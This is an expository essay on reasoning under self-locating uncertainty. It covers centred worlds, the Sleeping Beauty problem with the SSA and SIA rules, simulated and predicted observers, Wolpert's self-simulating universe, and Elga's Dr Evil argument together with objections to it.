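# Reasoning and deciding when you cannot tell which observer you are: originals, simulations, branches and predictions

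## What it means not to know which observer you are

Self-locating uncertainty, or indexical uncertainty, is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Philosophers of language and mind took it up in the 1960s and 1970s, and it has since become a problem in probability theory, cosmology and decision theory. In mild, everyday cases, a hiker with a good map doesn't know where she is on it, or a man wakes in the dark and doesn't know what time it is. Harder cases arise when the world contains several observers with exactly the same evidence.

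Suppose that technicians make an exact duplicate of a sleeping woman, including her memories of the evening before. They leave the original in a room on the east side of a building and put the duplicate in an identical room on the west side. When the two wake in the morning, each knows what the technicians did and wonders which one she is. Elga (2004) put a villain in the same position in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*.

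Now the technicians give both women a complete account of the world, including the position of every particle in the building, the history of both bodies and the train of thought that runs through both heads. Each woman reads that the original is in the east room, that the duplicate is in the west room, and that each of them is at this moment studying the account and wondering which one she is. She believes all of it, but she still cannot work out which woman she is, because every sentence is equally true for both readers.

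### Centred worlds

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis imagined two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit, and therefore know every proposition that is true in it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. A god who found out would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions.

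Lewis argued that a god could know which world he lives in and still not know which mountain he is on. One might object that the gods were never omniscient, because there may be a second world, the same in every quality, in which they have traded places, and a god who cannot tell which mountain he is on does not know which of these worlds is his. Lewis granted the second world for the sake of argument, but a god who is told that he lives in the first world could still, for all he knows, be on either of its two mountains. When he says "I am on the tallest mountain", he expresses a proposition, and he knows whether that proposition is true. He does not know that it is the one he has expressed, because that depends on who is speaking. Names don't help the woman in the white room either. If the original is called Ann and the duplicate Beth, she can be certain that Ann is in the east room without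 knowing whether she is Ann.

The usual solution is to divide the possibilities more finely. A proposition, as Lewis used the word, is a set of possible worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked observer and time in it. Lewis found a version of this idea in the work of W. V. Quine, who discussed a cat chased by a dog. The cat wants to be on the roof, but in a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while another is in the dog's jaws. The cat wants the centred world in which the marked cat is on the roof, and fears the one in which the marked cat is in the dog's jaws. The mark also needs a time, because an insomniac may know who he is, where he is and what sort of night he is having, and still wonder whether it is 3:49.

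The woman in the white room is therefore left with one possible world but two centred worlds. She can have a credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 1 in that possible world and still have to divide it between the two centres.

Lewis expected this change to leave decision theory almost as it was. Probabilities and values attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and the calculations stay the same. In his example, an amnesiac has worked out that he is lost in either Stanford's library, where the way out is down the stairs, or Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. He also knows that another amnesiac is lost in whichever library he is not in. If both men go down, one gets out and the other does not. Both outcomes are part of the same world, so a theory that assigns values only to whole worlds cannot count the first as good for him and the second as bad, which is the difference he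 has to weigh when choosing which way to go.

### Beliefs that need the word "I"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) approached the question through action. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

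Perry tried and failed to state that belief without the "I". "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had thought he was de Gaulle, he would have kept walking. Any other description has the same problem, because he must also believe that it describes him. A belief can even be about the right man without making him stop. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, Perry could have pointed at his reflection without recognizing himself, thought "he is making a mess", and sped up to catch him.

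Perry separated what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads each of them to look in his own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. Lewis instead changed the object of belief from a proposition to a property that the believer ascribes to himself. He thought Perry's scheme worked as well as his own but was more complicated than necessary. On either account, the two women can be in exactly the same frame of mind when each thinks "I am the original", even though one of them is wrong and has reasoned no worse than the other.

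The philosopher Ruth Millikan disputes that indexicals play this role. Her *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that acting does not generally require people to take account of the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to, and that the relations they do have to take account of are generally of other kinds. Perry's *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) revisits what he had meant and maintains that, in that sense, some indexicals are essential. The dispute is about how thought guides behaviour, and it does not seem to affect the example of the white rooms. Whatever the right theory of "I", a woman who finds out that she is in the east room has learned something that she did not learn from the complete account of the world.

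### Original, simulation, branch, prediction

A candidate is any observer that you might be, given all your evidence. It may be an original, like the woman whom the technicians duplicated. It may be a simulation, which is a computer process that goes through the same mental states as some historical person. It may be on one branch of a process that splits, like a physicist who has measured an electron but not yet read the dial, if both results occur, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds. Or it may be a prediction, as when someone who wants to know what a woman will choose runs a model of her so detailed that the model deliberates too.

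The roles overlap. A prediction of that kind is a simulation that somebody runs for a purpose, and a simulated woman may have a simulated duplicate. A role describes a candidate's relation to other things, which may not show up in anything the candidate sees, so a candidate can be unsure which role is theirs.

### Sleeping Beauty and two rules

The woman in the white room knows what the world is like. The problem is worse for someone who doesn't, when the number of candidates depends on which world they are in. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers mostly know from Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

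Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. A fair coin toss determines when they wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but all the wakings feel the same and nobody tells her the day. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin lands heads?

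Two answers seem obvious, 1/2 and 1/3. Halfers argue that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because it was 1/2 on Sunday and she already knew then that she would wake, so waking gives her no new information. Thirders argue that her credence on any one waking should be 1/3, because if the experiment were run many times, about a third of all wakings would happen in runs where the coin lands heads.

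Elga argued for 1/3 in two steps. Beauty may be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, since the two feel alike and the same propositions are true on both days. So the two tails situations deserve equal credence. The second step relies on the fact that the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, because they wake her on Monday whatever the result. If she learned that it was Monday, she should therefore give heads 1/2, as she would for any fair coin not yet tossed. So heads-and-Monday deserves the same credence as tails-and-Monday. All three credences are then equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

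Elga accepted that Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out any possible world. He thought her credence in heads changes because her location in time has become relevant to the coin. Heads has credence 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and an average of those two falls below 1/2. On Sunday, then, she is certain that her credence tomorrow will be 1/3 and expects neither new information nor any mental mishap in between, yet she stays at 1/2. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, a well-known norm of rational belief. Elga treated the case as evidence against the principle, but a halfer can as easily treat it as evidence against his argument. Either way, Lewis's prediction that little would change now looks too optimistic, because centred worlds raise a new question about how beliefs should change over time.

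Each answer follows from a general rule. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world, then reasons as if she were randomly drawn from that world's members of her reference class, the set of observers among whom she counts herself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were randomly drawn from all the observers she might possibly be, so she gives more credence to worlds with more of them.

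In symbols, let P(w) be the ordinary probability of a world w, n the number of observers in w with exactly her evidence, and N the number of observers in w who belong to her reference class. SSA makes her credence in w proportional to P(w) × n/N. SIA makes it proportional to P(w) × n. If Beauty's reference class consists of her own wakings in the experiment, n equals N whichever way the coin lands, and SSA leaves heads at 1/2. SIA weighs 1/2 × 1 for heads against 1/2 × 2 for tails, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works through both rules, with these results (the last row follows by division):

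| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA (halfing) | SIA (thirding) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday, given tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads, given Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The rules agree on the probability that it is Monday, given tails. Both assume an indifference principle, which says you should give equal credence to being each of the indistinguishable observers in a world. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, illustrates it with ten exact copies of a person in ten numbered rooms, each of whom should presumably give 10% credence to being in room 1. The rules start to disagree when different possible worlds contain different numbers of observers.

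People are drawn to SSA mostly because it keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 when Beauty wakes. She was certain that she would wake, so it seems wrong for waking to change her opinion of the toss. But as the last row of the table shows, a halfer who learns that it is Monday must give heads a probability of 2/3, even if the researchers have yet to toss the coin. SIA avoids this, and its reasoning is simple. Beauty cannot tell the three possible wakings apart, and each had an ordinary probability of 1/2, so SIA treats them equally. Armstrong observes that most people would like to say 1/2 on waking, say 1/2 again on hearing that it is Monday, and update in the standard way in between, but they cannot do all three. Counting successes does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether one counts wakings or runs of the experiment, and bets have a similar problem.

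Cosmologists need some rule of this kind even apart from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, pointed out that in a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, even if that somebody is only a brain that a black hole emitted by chance. Suppose one theory of such a universe puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin and another puts it at 3.1. It is practically certain on both theories that someone somewhere reads 2.7, so the fact that someone does cannot favour either. The fact that we read 2.7 can favour the first theory, because only a tiny fraction of observers would do so on the second. Bostrom proposed SSA to justify that inference. This is a good argument for having some rule, but it gives little reason to prefer SSA to SIA, which favours the same theory if the two universes contain about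 the same number of observers.

Both rules also have problems that are harder to see in Beauty's case because it involves so few wakings. Carlsmith imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a white room on heads, or a million people in white rooms on tails. Someone who accepts SIA and wakes in a white room should think the probability of heads is about one in a million. Carlsmith prefers SIA but counts this among the worst cases for it. SSA keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, but only with a suitable reference class. If Beauty's reference class also includes a great many people outside the experiment, her wakings make up almost twice as large a share of it on tails as on heads, and SSA's answer also moves towards 1/3. Bostrom set aside the general question of how to define the reference class.

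### Three senses of authority

People who consider these cases often want to rank the candidates. They feel that the original should know best, or that only the unsimulated observer's decision really counts. Such claims give one candidate authority over the others, which can mean three things. Epistemic authority is a claim to be believed, practical authority is a claim to have one's choice bind others, and moral authority is a claim to have one's interests count for more.

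One of Armstrong's principles is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision if her later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. Beauty can therefore commit on Sunday to what she will do at both later wakings, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten the commitment. Her ability to bind her later selves doesn't give her special knowledge of the coin on Sunday, and it would be strange to think that her comfort then matters more than theirs. If a researcher lets slip on Tuesday what day it is, Beauty learns the date and how the coin landed, but she gains no right to decide for her Monday self.

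Moral authority can be separated from the other two just as easily. The woman in the east room may have the better claim to her old house and her marriage, but that wouldn't make her any better at telling which room she is in, and the duplicate would make the same claim in the same words. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". They talk alike but want different things. He finds it far from obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three, and even less obvious when the copies are separate people in separate rooms.

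Someone who wakes in one of these situations can work through it in a natural order. First she lists the observers she might be, since she can assign credence only to possibilities she has thought of. Next she divides her credence among them, using SSA, SIA or some other rule. Then she chooses what to do, bearing in mind that anyone who shares her evidence is probably making the same choice. Armstrong thinks she can choose without settling the credences. She considers claims of authority last, because whether she should defer to the original depends on what the original knows, what the original can commit others to, and how likely she is to be the original herself.

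## Listing the observers you might be

An observer is a candidate only if they could have exactly your evidence, meaning everything you perceive and everything you seem to remember. This requirement is called the evidence test here. The duplicate in the west room passes because she remembers the same evening and wakes to the same white walls. Because your evidence can change, a list of candidates applies only to the moment when you make it. If the technicians had painted the west room blue and told both women so, the original would still have two candidates on her list while her eyes were shut, but she could rule one out by looking at a wall.

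Under a looser test, anything that chooses as you do also counts. This test comes from an argument about cooperation. Your opponent thinks much as you do, so she will probably do whatever you do, and you should choose with that in mind. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) follows Douglas Hofstadter in calling this superrationality. Your opponent may be twenty years older than you and live in another country. You know you are not her, but she passes the test if your decisions match.

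The evidence test and the choice test can give different lists when someone predicts your choice. A psychologist wants to know which of two envelopes a woman will take. She puts the woman's answers to forty questions about her habits into a formula, which outputs "left". The formula is right about nearly everyone. When the woman stands in front of the envelopes, she cannot be the formula, because she sees the envelopes and remembers breakfast, while the formula has no sight or memory. The evidence test therefore lists only the woman, but the choice test also lists the formula, because its output matches what she does.

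Suppose instead that the psychologist scans the woman and runs a full copy of her in a copy of the room until the copy reaches for an envelope. The copy has the woman's memories and seems to see two envelopes, so it passes both tests, and the woman has to admit that she may be the copy. Whether a prediction adds an observer to the list depends on how the psychologist made it, not on how often the psychologist is right, and the copy might predict the woman no better than the formula did. If the woman doesn't know which method the psychologist used, she should still list the copy, because she can't rule out the worlds that contain one.

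The tests can also give different results in the other direction. Two copies with the same evidence may choose differently if a random event in each brain tips the decision. For all she knows, each copy could be the other, but she can't count on the other to make the same choice.

Only the evidence test can be used to divide credence, because it makes no sense to have 30% credence that you are a formula. The choice test is for deciding what to do, and Kovarik and colleagues point out that using it this way depends on a disputed view of Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted your choice.

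### Could a simulation have your evidence?

Kovarik and colleagues study computer programs that play games after watching simulations of their own play, and assume that the programs cannot tell whether they are in a simulation. They consider two objections to that assumption, both of which apply more widely.

One argument is that no computer can simulate consciousness, so an observer who knows that she is conscious can conclude that she is not a simulation. Philosophers who think that a mind depends on how a system functions, whatever it is made of, reject the premise. John Searle defended something like it with his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers by following rules.

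Even if simulations are not conscious, a simulation of the woman would go through the same steps as she does and also conclude "I am conscious, so I am not a simulation". Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends partly on what evidence is. If evidence consists of conscious experience, the simulation has none, and the woman can leave it off her list. If evidence is whatever information a system can use in its reasoning, the simulation has all of hers, so she has to keep it on her list. Someone who accepts the objection still has to list flesh-and-blood duplicates and observers on other branches.

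Kovarik and colleagues say they have nothing new to add about human consciousness, but they think the objection has little force for a computer program. A program has access to its environment only through a stream of bits, and whoever runs it can, in principle, supply the same stream from a simulation. Developers already test simple agents in simulations that the agents cannot distinguish from deployment. If some future conscious machine could always distinguish the two, that would show only that nobody can deceive machines of that kind.

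They take the practical objection more seriously. A capable observer could pick an experiment at random, and the simulators would need to have the right result ready whatever she picked. They respond with a case in which simulating an observer plainly works. Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity, but each worries that the other will hold back. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each sends her a program that takes the numerical results of simulated rounds and returns an amount to give. Cecile may run the programs several times, but she pays out on only one of the runs. Unless her computer has a security hole, neither program can find out whether it is in that run.

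If the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts to make the payments, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the online banking systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply with the amount of interaction between the agent and the world, and to depend on how hard the agent tries to find out where it is. They respond to both objections by arguing that we should ask which agents can be simulated indistinguishably. For a given task, this means asking whether some agent is capable enough to do it and simple enough to simulate while doing it.

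This reply settles the question for Cecile's programs but not for people, who can look through telescopes and take their furniture apart. But an experiment that someone could have run but didn't isn't part of her evidence, so it doesn't remove anyone from her list. If she runs the experiment and gets a normal result, she can cross off only the simulations too crude to produce that result.

Cecile's programs also differ from people in that a program could know the whole arrangement except its own place in it. People who learned they lived in a simulation would normally have to revise their picture of the world, and would want to know who was running the simulation and why. The exception would be a universe that contains a simulation of itself.

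### A universe that simulates itself

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, it is mathematically possible for a universe to contain a computer that simulates that same universe. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Wolpert concludes that we could be running the computer that simulates us.

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, meaning everything else, and treats time as a series of steps. He relies on two assumptions. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds for a universe if some program, given any starting state and any number of steps, always finishes and outputs the correct state of that universe after those steps. The reverse thesis holds if the universe contains a computer that can run any program, with as much extra memory as the program needs.

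Someone in a universe of the second kind can therefore simulate any universe of the first kind by running the program that computes its states. "Simulate" here means that the computer eventually stops with, in its memory, a complete description of the other universe at the chosen time.

A problem arises when the universe being described is the one that contains the computer. The description must then cover the computer, whose state depends on the program in it. To write the program, you need to know the starting state of the universe, which includes the program you haven't written yet. It seems the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on forever.

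The logician Stephen Kleene had found the way out in 1938 with his second recursion theorem. A program can use its own complete text without storing all of it. The usual illustration, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives, is a program that prints itself. The same trick works in English:

> Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

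Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. The quotation contains only half of the text, and the reader rebuilds the rest by following the other half.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any computable function Q(x, y) there is a program e that returns Q(x, e) on every input x. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it already had access to its own text.

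Wolpert defines Q(x, y) as the state of the whole universe after t steps if the environment starts in state x and the computer starts with program y. Q is computable under the physical Church–Turing thesis. Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program e that takes x and returns Q(x, e), the state the universe reaches after t steps when the computer starts with e itself. The computer can run e under a version of the reverse thesis in which the computer starts with the program and reads x from its surroundings. It will stop with a description of the entire universe at step t, including itself and whoever is running it.

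The endless regress does not get in the way because, as Wolpert proves, the computer always finishes after step t. This also means nobody could use it to predict step t in advance. If it had finished by then, its memory at step t would contain a description of both that same memory and the environment, and so would be longer than itself. Instead, the computer is still partway through its work at step t, and it has to describe that unfinished state.

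Wolpert does not claim that either thesis is true of our universe. He allows the "universe" to be an isolated region described in coarse detail, and he leaves quantum mechanics and relativity for later work. The no-cloning theorem, which forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, may rule out self-simulation at the quantum level.

Other physicists dispute that anyone could compute our universe. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that physical reality has content that no algorithm can capture, which would make the physical Church–Turing thesis false. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that nature would then have to compute things that no Turing machine can, and that nobody has found a process that does. The reply seems right. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, no program can tell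 for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. But any laptop can still run the patterns step by step, which is all a simulator needs to do.

The energy a simulation would need is a stronger objection. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, uses the link between information and energy to argue that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. A blog post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that Vazza has only ruled out computing the whole universe in the finest detail under the physics we know, which Bostrom never proposed. That defence does not help with self-simulation, where the computer must run on our physics and describe everything in its universe. Wolpert's proof removes the suspicion that self-simulation is contradictory, but it gives no reason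 to think that anyone could get enough energy to do it.

It also isn't enough to add an observer to anyone's list. Wolpert's definition concerns what is in the computer's memory at the end, so a computer could satisfy it by staying blank until step t and then copying down its surroundings. Wolpert calls this cheating and prevents it by cutting the computer off from its environment early on. But a program might still reach the right description without going through anyone's thoughts, much as the psychologist's formula reached the word "left". To get a second observer with your evidence, one must also assume that the computation goes through your mental states.

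### Which instance is you

Suppose a woman runs a program that simulates her running that same program. Wolpert holds that both women are her, and that it is meaningless to ask which is the real one, because no physical test could distinguish them. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) similarly holds that you are your "self state", which need not be realised in an object in the world you now experience.

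Wolpert may well be right that neither woman has a better claim to the name. The question "Which of them am I?" is harder to dismiss, since Lewis's gods had no test either and still lacked a piece of knowledge. The two women can also have different futures. The program stops once it has worked out step t, so the inner woman's history ends there, while the outer woman has already lived past it. If she knows t, she can rule out being the inner woman once her clock has passed it. She can't do this if the program never stops, as in one of Wolpert's examples.

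Wolpert describes a universe whose simulation of itself stays accurate only up to a certain time, when the people in it "split" into a simulating and a simulated version. Someone who knew the split was coming could sensibly wonder which version she was. Wolpert adds that we can never be sure we are not in such a universe because, by Rice's theorem, no single program can answer questions of this kind correctly for every universe. That conclusion is too strong, since the lack of a general method does not rule out finding the answer for one particular universe.

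Self-simulation also means that simulations need not form a stack with a base level. Wolpert draws a graph with an arrow from each universe to every universe it can simulate. A universe that can simulate itself has an arrow back to itself, and there may be longer loops, in which aliens simulate us while we simulate them. If the base level is the level that nothing else simulates, a closed loop of two or more universes has no base level. A universe simulated only by itself would be at the base level by this definition, but it would still be simulated.

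The delay complicates this, because if every simulation runs behind its simulator, a chain of them cannot return to exactly where it began. Wolpert says it can "spiral", arriving at an indistinguishable copy of the first universe that runs at a different pace. A spiral may have an outermost universe that nobody simulates. Its inhabitants would be right to say they were at the base level, but everyone further in would say so too, on the same evidence.

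### Two common mistakes

The list should include only observers whose evidence matches yours, but it is easy to include others by mistake. In a big enough universe, there are people very like you whose watches show a different time. They may belong to your reference class, and so count toward N in the formula for SSA, but they do not count toward n. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which two programs watch a simulation of themselves playing a game and then play it for real. If the simulated players had nothing to watch, a program that has watched the simulation knows it is not in that simulation. For the programs to be unsure whether they are the simulated players, those players must also be able to watch simulations of their own.

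The opposite mistake is to leave out levels that your evidence doesn't rule out. The argument "I am the one running the simulation, so I can't be in it" fails, because in a self-simulation the woman inside the computer makes it too. Searching the computer and finding nobody there doesn't show that the simulated level is empty either. Wolpert considers simulators who use fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The simulated universe would look like noise to them, and if they lost the key they would have no practical way to read it, but life inside would go on as normal. You can list such a level without thinking it likely. Leaving it off amounts to giving it a credence of 0, which no later evidence can raise by ordinary updating.

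## Dividing credence among indistinguishable observers

Once you have listed the observers you might be, you still have to decide how likely you are to be each of them. If they all live in the same possible world, the usual rule is the indifference principle, which gives them equal credence. Its best-known defence is Elga's "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief".

### The threat to Dr Evil

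Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has built a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory and put an exact duplicate of him inside. The duplicate always has the same experiences as Dr Evil, so he is now reading the same message. If the duplicate acts out a surrender within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

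The Force cannot reach Dr Evil, so the threat can only work by making him doubt that he is Dr Evil. He might reply that he was certain who he was before the message came, that he doesn't care about duplicates, and that he can carry on as before. Elga thinks this reply is mistaken. Dr Evil and his duplicate both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and Dr Evil knows that one of them is wrong. We should normally trust our memories, but not when we would have the same ones whether or not they were true. For example, if you knew that tickling left no trace in your memory, remembering no tickling in the last five minutes would be no evidence that you hadn't been tickled.

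So Dr Evil should have some doubt. Elga makes the stronger claim that his credence in being the duplicate should be exactly 1/2. If a 50% risk of torture matters more to him than blowing up the Earth, he should surrender. The principle applies to times as well as people. If a man in the locked trunk of his car knows that he will wake at one o'clock, forget waking, and wake again at two, then when he wakes he should assign a credence of 1/2 to each hour.

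The principle does not require equal credence in every situation that would feel like this one. If you were a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying all your experiences, you would be in a different possible world from the one you think you live in, and you can reasonably consider that very unlikely. It's different if you believe that your own world contains such brains. Elga borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program supplying their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of the brains are in the same state as he is, he should think he is probably one of them.

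Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance. Suppose he had filled his station with 300 brains in vats, all in states that matched his own and all facing torture if they surrendered. When the message arrived there would be 302 candidates, and Dr Evil would be over 99% confident that he was one of the brains, so he should refuse. The Force could respond with thousands of copies of its own, and Dr Evil with millions. Anyone who accepts the principle has to accept that whoever makes the most copies of you can give you a selfish reason to do what they want, though this doesn't show that the principle is false.

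### The argument from a coin toss

Elga argues for the principle with a simpler case. A man called Al knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps, and that he and the duplicate will wake in indistinguishable states. To show that on waking he should give credence 1/2 to being Al, Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al whatever the result, so Al should be as confident that he is Al as he would have been without the toss.

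Elga then makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

- It is 10%, because he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the result.
- It is still 10% on the supposition that he is Al, because the duplication happens in the same way on heads and on tails.
- It is also 10% on the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

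If the second claim is right, tails-and-Al is nine times as likely as heads-and-Al, and if the third is right, so is tails-and-duplicate. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has 90% in total, each has 45%. Heads-and-Al has a ninth of that, 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. Al's credence in being Al is 45% plus 5%, or 1/2.

The argument depends mainly on the third claim, which Elga calls the controversial one. He defends it by changing the experiment so that only one man wakes. On heads the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and on tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is what the third claim supposes. Elga argues that the man who wakes should still give heads 10%, because he has neither gained nor lost any information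 about the toss. He should not conclude from his memories of being Al that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. If that reasoning were sound, Al could predict the night before that whoever woke up would be confident of heads, even though the coin would probably land tails.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this is circular. In the version where both men wake, suppose Al is 90% confident that he is Al. He then gives 9% to heads-and-Al and 9% to tails-and-duplicate. If he wakes in the coma experiment, he learns that one of these is true, so his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. In general, if p is the chance of heads and a is his credence in being Al, his credence in heads becomes

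pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

For any coin that could land either way, this equals p only if a is 1/2. Al can therefore start with any credence in being Al without contradicting himself, and the coma experiment will yield that same credence.

Elga replied by email that the argument is not circular if one accepts the claim about the coma as a premise and finds it plausible for reasons other than indifference. He does, but Azhar and colleagues do not, and they seem to be right. Al wakes knowing that the coin landed heads if he is Al and tails if he isn't. Whether that should change his credence in heads depends on how likely he is to be Al, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still think equal credence is reasonable for someone who has no reason to favour either candidate, and they agree that Dr Evil should surrender.

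### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that equal credence is even a good default. He thinks this default confuses risk with uncertainty, a distinction he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has a similar reason to assign a particular probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. In Weatherson's view, we begin in uncertainty and need knowledge to turn it into risk, and Dr Evil has no such knowledge about which man he is.

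Weatherson represents an uncertain opinion by a range of probabilities. Dr Evil's credence in being the duplicate might be the range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1, and his credence in being Dr Evil would be the same range. He would then treat the two candidates alike without giving either 1/2. This defeats the most natural argument for indifference, which is that any other answer favours one candidate for no reason.

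Weatherson also reaches a different conclusion about the coma experiment. He compares Al to Jane, whose neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about horses. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the number he rolled matches the winning horse. Her credence that the die landed on two was exactly 1/6, but it is now as vague as her credence that horse number two won. Al's credence in heads likewise becomes vague once he knows that the coin's result matches his identity. If his credence in being Al covers the range from 0.2 to 0.8, then by the formula above his credence in heads spreads from 10% to a range of about 3% to 31%. Elga thought Al should stay at 10% because he has no reason to move up or down, but Weatherson answers that the lack of a reason to move doesn't justify staying at 10%.

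Weatherson also questions what Elga means by evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that your evidence is what you know. On this view, if Dr Evil knows that he is on the moon, he has evidence that the duplicate lacks and can rule out being the duplicate. Weatherson doesn't rest his case on this, since Elga would reject Williamson's view. He also doesn't rest it on a puzzle about a woman in one of a thousand coloured cells arranged in a circle, each indistinguishable from its neighbours. She seems to have to give equal credence to being in the green cell she can see and being in the red one on the far side. Elga could avoid that result by counting two situations as alike only if they are indistinguishable from all the same situations.

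Indifference also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. In another of Weatherson's stories, Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg in invisible ink. Indifference requires Morgan to give every number the same credence. Any credence above 0 would make the total exceed 1, so she must give each number 0, even though she is certain that she has one of them. This breaks countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability that one of a list of exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is endless.

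Dr Evil has also made the duplicates immortal. He wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on their right legs. Morgan wonders whether the number on her left leg is at least as large as the number on her right. If the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are small enough, so the probability is 0, and the same is true for any other left number. But if the right number is 68, only 68 of the infinitely many possible left numbers are too small, so the probability is 1, and this too is true for any right number. She therefore knows that reading her left leg would make her certain the answer is no, while reading her right leg would make her certain it is yes.

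The best reply is that spreading credence evenly over an infinite list is a problem for everyone. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave up countable additivity because someone might know only that a number is a whole number, a case that doesn't involve uncertainty about who one is. A defender of indifference could limit the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates.

Weatherson tries to block this with a case in which infinity is only a remote possibility. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates of him and rolls once for both. If they escape too, he makes four more and rolls again, doubling the number each time until a six comes up. Odysseus, who may be any of these men, calculates that his chance of torture is 1/6, since it depends on a fair die. But however many men there turn out to be, Dr Evil tortures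 more than half of them, so Odysseus also calculates that his chance is above 1/2.

The problem arises because the rounds can continue without limit. If Dr Evil stopped at the twentieth round and tortured everyone in it, Odysseus's chance of torture would no longer be 1/6 in every round. Using SIA, he would give about two fifths of his credence to being in the last round, where torture is certain, so his overall chance of torture would be about 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 1/6 = 1/2. The two calculations then agree, so the case gives no reason to distrust the principle when the number of candidates is bounded.

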